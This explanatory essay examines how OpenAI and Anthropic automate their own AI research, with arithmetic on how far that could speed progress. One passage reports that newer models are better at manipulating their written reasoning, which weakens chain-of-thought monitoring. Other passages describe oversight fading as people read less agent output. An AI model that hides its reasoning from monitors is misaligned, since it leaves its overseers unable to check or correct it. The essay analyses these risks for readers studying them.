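# How Far AI Developers Differ on Automating Their Own Research, and Whether the Difference Makes AI Safer

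## What does it mean for an AI developer to automate its own research?

AI R&D (research and development) automation is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of general capability, now do this every day. OpenAI uses the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic uses Claude, and Google DeepMind uses Gemini to write programs, run experiments and check results when developing the models that will replace them. Staff often start using a new model for this work before the public can.

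The idea is much older than these companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. People still disagree about whether it would, and much of the disagreement depends on fairly simple arithmetic.

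In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a private workshop where company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters discussed where automating AI research could lead. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report two worries from the workshop. One is that as AI does more of the research, people inside the company will see and understand less of it. The other is that if the research speeds up, everybody will have less time to notice a dangerous new ability, or a system pursuing goals nobody meant it to have. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push the companies to automate as fast as they can anyway.

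### From an idea to a finished model

A frontier model is a very large neural network. Its developer first trains it for weeks or months on text and other data (pre-training), then trains it further on worked examples, feedback and practice problems (post-training), and then runs it for users (inference). The one big training run depends on a great many small experimental ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of the computing power, or "compute", that OpenAI devoted to R&D in 2024, and that experiments used the rest.

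The research organisation Epoch AI sorted the work by phase of the research cycle rather than by stage of training, because experiments and code are part of every stage. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US database of occupations and their tasks, lists more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

Suppose a team wants to make a model better at mathematics. It has to *decide* whether to give a new post-training recipe a large share of the company's chips. It *designs* an experiment, such as a comparison of the new recipe with the old one on a small model. It then *builds* the experiment by writing the code and perhaps a simulated environment in which the model can practise. During the *run*, the team monitors the training and corrects it when it goes wrong. Afterwards, it *analyzes* the scores, especially the unexpected ones.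 Finally, it *communicates* the main findings, typically in a memo, which the team uses to make its next decision.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, the AI assists while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement, and it acknowledges that future systems may make progress in ways very different from a human workflow. The difference between 4 and 5 matters when a company announces that its model "leads" some share of its research.

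### Four things that people confuse

The first is AI writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. This figure covers very little beyond the build phase.

To automate experiments, a developer needs an AI agent, a system that can use tools and act over many steps. A person sets the goal and the measure of success, for example "make this training program run faster without breaking it". The agent then rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again.

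Deciding which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach is a different kind of work. Researchers call this judgment "taste". Anthropic reported in the same article that Claude was still far behind skilled people in this respect, but showed early signs of improvement.

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In *full* RSI, they repeatedly carry out all six phases without human researchers. A company could have AI write all of its code and still be far from full RSI.

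Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of tests of AI ability for the two lower levels but none for the two upper ones. This gap matters because full automation requires the upper levels, and they warn that hard data on those may only appear shortly before full automation does.

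The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) also has no agreed meaning. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some people use it for any feedback from models to better models. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, or for a process that runs without people. RSI began years ago by the loosest of these definitions and has not begun by the strictest. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that words such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover quite different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research.

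### Why faster tasks do not mean equally faster progress

Uplift is how much more a researcher produces with AI help than without it. The acceleration factor is the pace of AI progress divided by the pace at an earlier time or without AI, so a factor of 2 means progress is twice as fast. Uplift is nearly always the larger number, and headlines tend to report it as if it were the acceleration factor.

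Coding agents increase the amount of code written more than they increase a researcher's whole output, and they speed up AI progress even less. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that this more than doubled a researcher's whole output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that staff who worked four times as fast would make AI progress go about 1.75 times as fast.

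"More productive" can mean working faster or producing more value. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked about the two separately, defining value by what the worker's team or leadership would care about. Speed can easily increase more than value. For example, an engineer with an AI assistant may fix old bugs and build small tools that would not otherwise have been worth the time. This work is useful, but it is worth less per hour than the work that was worth doing without the assistant.

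Most of the shrinkage has a simple cause. Computer designers know it as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 80 hours of that work tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 while the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining work would still take 20 hours, so the project could never be more than 5 times faster.

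Past a certain point, a developer gains more by automating a new kind of task than by getting better at the ones it has already automated. According to the formula, making the AI ten times faster again, from 10 to 100, raises the total speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8. Extending the AI from 80% of the work to 90%, at the old speed, raises the total to 5.3. The new kinds of task are mostly on the upper rungs.

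Earlier interviews by Epoch AI give some evidence about the size of *f*. Researchers described forming hypotheses as quick and implementing them as slow, which suggests that AI can take over most of the hours. But the formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same size, and it may grow. At Anthropic, people now have so much more code to read that human review has become a bottleneck. Writing code faster also doesn't shorten the training runs themselves, which can take weeks.

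### When progress can speed itself up

Amdahl's law describes a single gain. Good had something else in mind, a gain that pays for the next one.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, reduce this to one number, *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. Software here means algorithms, data and everything else except chips.

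Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient means twice as much research effort each month. If *r* is exactly 1, then by the time the running total has doubled, monthly effort has doubled too, and the next doubling takes just as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, monthly effort grows faster than the total and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before: ten months, then 8.7, then 7.6. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer. Progress continues, but it slows down. (In general each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as its predecessor.)

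The outcome depends on whether *r* is above or below 1, and the evidence puts it close to 1. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of 1.4 for image-recognition training, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for computer chess. Allowing for limited compute, they regard anything from 0.5 to 2 as reasonable for AI software, and they gave about even odds that software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration if no human obstacle got in the way. They also expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as the software nears physical limits, so even a sustained acceleration would level off.

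Scarce compute is the main reason to adjust these numbers downward. An automated researcher that thinks of ten times as many experiments still needs chips to run them on. If research effort depends equally on thinking and on compute for experiments, doubling the thinking alone raises effort by about 41%. An *r* of 1.4 then shrinks to an effective 0.7, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. The even split is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real one. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can substitute for compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The Cunningham paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the findings as inconclusive.

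One reply to the compute argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Another is that a developer whose models sell well can buy more chips, although this loop is slower because it depends on power stations and chip factories.

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI does all the research. They multiply three responses together: how much algorithms improve with more research effort (*r* again), how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning progress keeps getting faster without added staff or compute.

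They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their rough estimates are 1 for the first response and 6.5 for the third, so the second has to exceed about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make research about 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, Claude models gained 16 points and Anthropic's technical staff came to report a fourfold uplift, or about 9% per point. The authors think the fourfold figure is itself too high.

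By this estimate, the loop was not self-sustaining. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from little measurable help to a great deal, and the latest points were probably worth more than the early ones. It is decent evidence about early 2026 but weak evidence about 2027. Progress can also speed up a lot without being self-sustaining. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had recently made about two years' progress in one year, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026).

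### What the experts dispute

The CSET workshop participants kept talking past one another, and Toner and colleagues attribute this to different pictures of how automation would proceed. In the first, AI does a growing share of the work, the productivity boost grows from 20% to tenfold to a thousandfold, and each bottleneck is overcome before it matters much. In the second, automation spreads just as far, but improvements get harder to find and capabilities level off. In the third, some tasks remain hard to automate and limit the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law describes. In the fourth, an "expanding pie", people keep discovering that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so research may go very fast with humans still central to it.

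This is hard to settle with data because optimists and sceptics can each explain away the other side's best evidence. In mid-2025, frontier models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists blamed a shortage of software tools that would soon be fixed. When AI takes over more research tasks, optimists see momentum, and sceptics reply that these were the easy tasks, with clear instructions and answers that are quick to check. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) formalises the sceptical view by treating the AI agent as a robot that picks the lowest apples, the easiest tasks, first. Some kinds of improvement also run out. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast.

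Participants also disagreed about whether a system good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Some thought this was obvious. Others expected the system to need large amounts of fresh data, or slow trial and error, for each new field. If they are right, large effects on the world would come some time after an AI company became highly automated, and governments could use that time.

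Two METR authors consider reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including limits on data and compute and skills too specific to AI research, and find none of them overwhelming. They "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". That seems about right, and it is a weaker claim than either camp would like. The optimists' case would be stronger if AI moves from experiments to ideas faster than it moved from coding to experiments. The expanding pie argument would be stronger if human researchers at these companies are still busy in two years with tasks that did not exist before.

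### Five ways for developers to differ

The developers differ in at least five respects, so it makes little sense to rank them on a single scale of how far along they are.

Developers differ in their stated goal. OpenAI has set a date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), while another developer could aim only to make its human staff faster. Developers also differ in the resources they commit. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. The most useful number would be how much each developer spends on running AI for research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this.

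Third, developers differ in the work they hand over to AI, both in how high up the ladder the AI works and in how closely a person checks it. Fourth, they differ in how much they disclose. Outsiders learn nearly everything they know about the other differences from what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", so a developer may look cautious only because it publishes little.

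The fifth is the conditions for stopping. Several developers have set an AI R&D threshold, a level of research ability at which the company's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Whether the company would slow down after crossing it, or only add more monitoring and continue, depends on the framework's wording and on who decides.

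## What has OpenAI promised and reported?

The most visible difference between OpenAI and the other frontier developers is that OpenAI has set dates for its goal of automating research. In a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to the news site AI Productivity, the intern was to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run large models. Heaven reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) that by March 2026 the company was calling the automated researcher its "North Star" and combining its work on reasoning models and agents to build it. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target.

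### What counts as an intern

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the post that announced the result, OpenAI defined an intern as an AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while a person directs it, and the definition covers some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and assessed its own result. Gear Live also noted how much the qualifiers matter: the tasks are well defined, a person directs the work, and the work lasts days rather than months.

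The wording in March was somewhat bolder. Heaven described an "autonomous AI research intern" that would handle tasks of a few days. The September description omitted "autonomous" and added human direction. OpenAI may have meant this all along, since interns normally have supervisors.

A bigger problem is that the definition includes no success rate. An agent "can carry out" three-day tasks whether it completes one in ten or nine in ten. The claim is probably true because it is weak. The multi-day part has the least public evidence, since the longest tasks whose results OpenAI discussed in September would take a person four to eight hours.

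The 2028 target leaves even more room for interpretation. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes this to mean a system that could set its own research questions. In Toner and colleagues' levels, the intern does engineering and experiments, and the researcher would have to come up with ideas. It's much easier to check whether a program runs than whether an idea was good, so if OpenAI grades itself again in 2028, outsiders will find the grade harder to check.

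### What the September figures measure

The usage data in the same post is more informative than the milestone, but most of it counts activity. The data covers most agent use, and "researcher" means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated both figures at the prices it charges outside customers, so neither is what the computing cost the company. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the chart for the median researcher was close to zero in February, reached about $150 in June, and climbed steeply from late July to roughly $600. He guessed that staff had just got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the jump may reflect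 a higher price per token (the fragment of text by which companies bill) rather than more work.

The gap between the two figures also shows how uneven the use was. In a group of 100 researchers, the top ten would have spent at least $70,000 a day combined, and the bottom fifty at most about $30,000. A minority of heavy users therefore accounts for much of the total, and the median is a poor guide to their spending.

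The figure that got the most attention was that the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had still been below the human total. Kahn misreported the figure as more than three days of research *output* per human day, but it measures only running time. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts it to 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. Three agents that run for a full workday and produce nothing useful still add three agent-workdays. Even when an agent succeeds, an hour of its time could be worth much more than an hour of a person's, if the job is to rewrite a large program, or almost nothing, if the job is to watch a training run that never goes wrong.

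The 3.1 figure shows that the way people work has changed. Someone running several agents presumably spends more of the day giving instructions and reading results, and less typing code.

OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. The number rose alongside wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI acknowledges that its supply of compute also grew a lot over the same period. Experiments need compute, so having more of it could have raised the number even without agents. The added experiments may also be less useful on average, since agents make it easy to run tests that researchers would previously have skipped.

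OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens into the categories of Epoch AI's taxonomy to see what work the agents were doing. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring have grown notably since then. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens.

AI may do almost none of the planning, but this last figure is poor evidence for that because it measures the share of tokens, and decisions are short. Canceling a project can take one sentence, far less text than the thousands of lines of code needed to build it. Even if agents made half of OpenAI's research decisions, planning could still be a tiny share of their tokens. Better evidence is OpenAI's direct statement that people still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether a system gets scaled up, put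 on hold or released.

Only one of the September measures tracks whether the agents succeed. OpenAI had an AI classifier review past sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent completed it. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

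The count of interventions does not distinguish a one-line reminder from a complete rescue. The classifier also left out sessions whose outcome it could not determine. Those probably include a lot of open-ended research, where success is hard to define, so the measured success rates may be too high. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so as they learn what agents are good at, the success rate goes up even if the agents stay the same.

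The most convincing evidence in the post is more modest and concerns how often researchers ask colleagues for help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another human-staffed channel. Researchers have little reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless the agent's answers are good enough, so this evidence is harder to explain away than a spending figure. However, it covers only troubleshooting, which is a real bottleneck but a much narrower task than choosing what to research.

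### The November update

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It gives the share of delegated tasks that agents finish without human intervention, which the September report lacked. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise.

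A month after OpenAI declared in September that it had an intern, its agents still failed or needed help on about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. The intern therefore needs a lot of human direction, which the definition allows.

The "jagged" in the title refers to the agents' uneven performance. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software. Both kinds of task belong to the lower levels of AI research. Agents evidently still usually fail in large areas of coding, the part of research that people tend to assume AI has already taken over.

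Usage kept growing. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day, about four times the August figure. Average running time reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, nearly twice August's 3.1, though the two averages may not have exactly the same denominator. Spending seems to have grown faster than running time, but we can't tell why from the published figures. The agents may have used more expensive models or done more per hour, or ordinary researchers may have been catching up with the heavy users, which would raise the median more than the average.

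OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that trade would leave them indifferent, six people with agents are worth about ten without, an uplift of roughly 1.7. The implied uplift is lower if the team would lose its least productive members first. This is only what people think they would do, but it is a useful corrective to the 5.7 figure, because people who work with several agents a day do not value them as highly as several extra colleagues.

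In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all the ideas OpenAI asked about. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pre-training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. This is the kind of change predicted by the optimists, who expect AI to move from experiments to ideas. However, a few recollections about two models don't establish a trend, and "helped to generate" could mean many things.

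In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the sceptic Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's data from the same report with forecasts based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September. Naam found that this was 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

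The gap is too large to be entirely an artefact, but some of it may be. Naam discusses the objection that researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, whereas benchmark tasks normally have solutions. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard for this kind of work. An agent that succeeds half the time on a three-hour task is well worth using if a researcher can spot a failure in five minutes, but not if the failure is subtle and ends up in a training run. Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as horizons for real research, but a weaker reason to think that the agents make little difference to OpenAI's researchers.

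Despite these criticisms, Naam credits OpenAI with setting the standard for transparency. OpenAI argues that it and other companies should be required to track their progress toward RSI publicly.

### Why OpenAI is pursuing it

In the September post, OpenAI gives two main reasons for automating research. The first is that automated research can make advanced AI cheaper, so that more people benefit from it. The second is that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, working on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI systems.

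In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI directs its research toward RSI because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". The company's post does not give this reason. Pachocki adds that this does not make a great acceleration the right choice for the research community as a whole. The goal already affects what OpenAI works on. Pachocki believes the company could make its models better at mathematics research, but it does not prioritise this because RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

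Past progress gives the alignment argument some support. Pachocki points out that progress in alignment has been tied to progress in AI generally, and gives the example of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. This became possible only when models learned to reason in writing. But the example also counts against the argument, because the same kind of progress is now making the monitoring less reliable. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, as newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

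In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different difficulty, which is that an automated alignment researcher is technically very close to recursive self-improvement. This seems right, because a system that can design, run and interpret experiments on a model's honesty can do the same for its mathematical ability. Whether automation helps alignment more than capability then depends on how a company divides its compute and agents between them, and OpenAI's September data doesn't include that breakdown.

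Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence against other people's AI. Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't quite circular, since a defender does need capable systems if others are going to build dangerous ones anyway. But every developer can make the same argument about every other, and it only works if the defensive systems are themselves aligned.

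OpenAI writes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full RSI, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities. It wants useful automated research but says it should not necessarily pursue *rapid* RSI. It paused some training in the summer after a security incident, and Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

These positions are compatible if there is a stable place to stop between an automated researcher under human supervision and a process that runs without people. OpenAI has not shown that there is one. Supervision can decrease gradually as each human researcher runs more agents and reads less of each one's output, so there may be no obvious moment when people stop being in charge.

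## What has Anthropic reported about Claude's part in building Claude?

Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its research Claude already does, and it warns that the trend could end with people losing control of AI. Both appear in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies how powerful AI will affect society. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has not announced a date for an automated AI researcher.

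### Code, output and quality

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is Claude's share of the lines that engineers merged into the production codebase in May. That share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the figure at 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower number is probably a slight undercount, because the company can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than from people. But a count of lines doesn't measure human effort, since an engineer may have given Claude one sentence of instruction for a line or spent an afternoon correcting it.

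The baseline for the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer is unclear. Favaro and Clark compare 2026 with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and lower the multiple. The difference matters little, since Anthropic already calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

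The fourfold uplift comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. Anthropic asked them to compare how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, with how much they would have produced without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition is a good one because it excludes work that people take on only because AI makes it quick. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it without Claude.

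Anthropic believes the true uplift in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in its February Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers of its models. METR (2026) criticised that survey for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

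Still, the answers have changed a lot. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Respondents reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive, and most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. In another survey seven months later, the median answer was a fourfold increase. The surveys asked different questions, so the ratio between their results means little, but different wording probably can't explain such a large change.

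Anthropic staff don't fully agree on how good Claude's code is, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so catching a third is a real gain, but a company that relied on this reviewer alone would still miss most of them.

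Anthropic also had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate is not directly comparable with the 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without help in October, because Anthropic's hardest category contains problems without a clear specification, some of which are quick to solve.

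### Running experiments

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4. That is the time needed to reach a fixed speedup, not the best result a person could get in a week, so it doesn't show that Claude is 13 times better than a person. The size of a speedup also depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is much more reliable, since they all had the same task.

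The test is also about as favourable to an AI agent as a research task can be, because someone else has chosen the goal and the score is a time that can be measured within minutes. In April, Anthropic let agents design their own experiments on an alignment problem, but people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

### The "next step" test

Anthropic built a test of research judgment from its own staff's work. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was investigating something open-ended, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments in these sessions where the researcher chose a direction that led the work off course before it recovered. It showed Claude models the session up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the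 researcher had proposed the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% of them in April 2026.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, and it says the comparison isn't like for like. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude now has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. In more than a third of the cases, Mythos Preview failed to beat a step that had turned out to be a detour.

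A footnote to the essay describes the opposite test, on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic ran this test to check whether the judge, also a Claude model, was biased towards Claude. A judge that always preferred Claude's suggestions would have done so here too, so the result rules out bias that strong, but the judge could still slightly favour Claude in close cases.

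Combining the two results gives a rough estimate, assuming every research decision is one of these two kinds. Claude's step would be the better one more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in over two thirds of their decisions (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). They presumably go wrong less often than that. Hindsight distorts both sets, though, because sensible steps sometimes turn out badly and poor ones sometimes turn out well.

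The improvement from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 more wins in 129. That suggests Claude is getting better at such choices, but it isn't enough to extrapolate from. Anthropic argues that the test is relevant because day-to-day research is largely a chain of next steps. That's true, but the test doesn't cover choosing the question those steps are meant to answer.

### Does research need better judgment to speed up?

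Favaro and Clark respond to the objection that humans still do the work that matters most. In their view, ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. They therefore argue that the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good taste.

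The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. If choosing directions is 5% of the original work and stays that size, automating everything else could make research up to 20 times faster. That gain would be enormous but limited. Gains can compound without limit only if each improvement makes the next one easier to get, and automating a high share of the work doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic itself reports that it is short of human review and that its staff have more new ideas than it can pursue.

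The essay describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls but today's AI spreads through the economy. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of its measures has levelled off yet. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks this is probably where the world is heading. The third is full RSI, where the supply of compute sets the pace and small flaws in one model's values could grow as it builds its successors. Favaro and Clark write that "we are not there yet," and they do not consider full RSI inevitable.

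### From April to the August Risk Report

Anthropic changed its explanation for the pace of its progress during 2026. In April it reported that its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had begun to rise faster. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card (the document on tests and risks that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic credited the faster rise to human research, not AI. The index also lags, because a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, and the model's own contribution to research appears only in later models' scores.

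In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model was "well below" its human engineers at automated AI R&D and was improving at the expected rate. This is less reassuring than it sounds because AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace the researchers. METR's main complaint about the February Risk Report, which applies here too, was that Anthropic's argument did not account for this possibility.

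Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This does not necessarily conflict with the fourfold poll result. Redwood Research's best guess was that a true fourfold uplift for staff would speed up AI progress by about 1.75 times, and Anthropic thinks the true uplift was lower.

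Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low". A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating has "noticeably less conviction" behind it than before, because Claude had saturated the best tests. Once models score near the top of a test, the test can't measure how much better the next one is. The rating then has to depend more on staff surveys and Anthropic's own judgment, which METR had found to be weak evidence in May.

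Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Outsiders who test only public models may therefore underestimate what the company's internal models can do.

A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more alarmed. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the August report, because Amodei was writing about the whole industry and the report covered events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But the stated answer to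 when AI became the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress was "not yet" in April and "since roughly this summer" in September, and no published measurement dates the change.

### What it means that Claude "led" 26% of the work

On 17 September, Anthropic published more systematic figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much AI R&D the AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. As of August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D. The Chinese news outlet 界面 (Jiemian) reports in *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) that more than 90% of the tasks were at or above the "AI collaborates" level.

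On Epoch AI's scale, "leads" is level 4 out of 5. If Anthropic used the word in the same sense, people still gave the instructions and signed off on the work in that 26%, so "led" does not mean that Claude chose the research or worked alone.

If Claude's role was at the level of "leads" or above in 26% of the work and at "collaborates" or above in more than 90%, then Claude worked alongside people without leading in roughly two thirds of it. Claude had a smaller role, or none, in less than a tenth.

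Amdahl's law limits how much this could speed up research. Assuming the 26% is a share of the hours that the work would take without AI, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if Claude did its part instantly and nothing else changed. To double the pace, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. So in August the shared work probably mattered at least as much as the work Claude led, and a rise in the 26% would be only one way for research to accelerate.

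### A forecast, not a target

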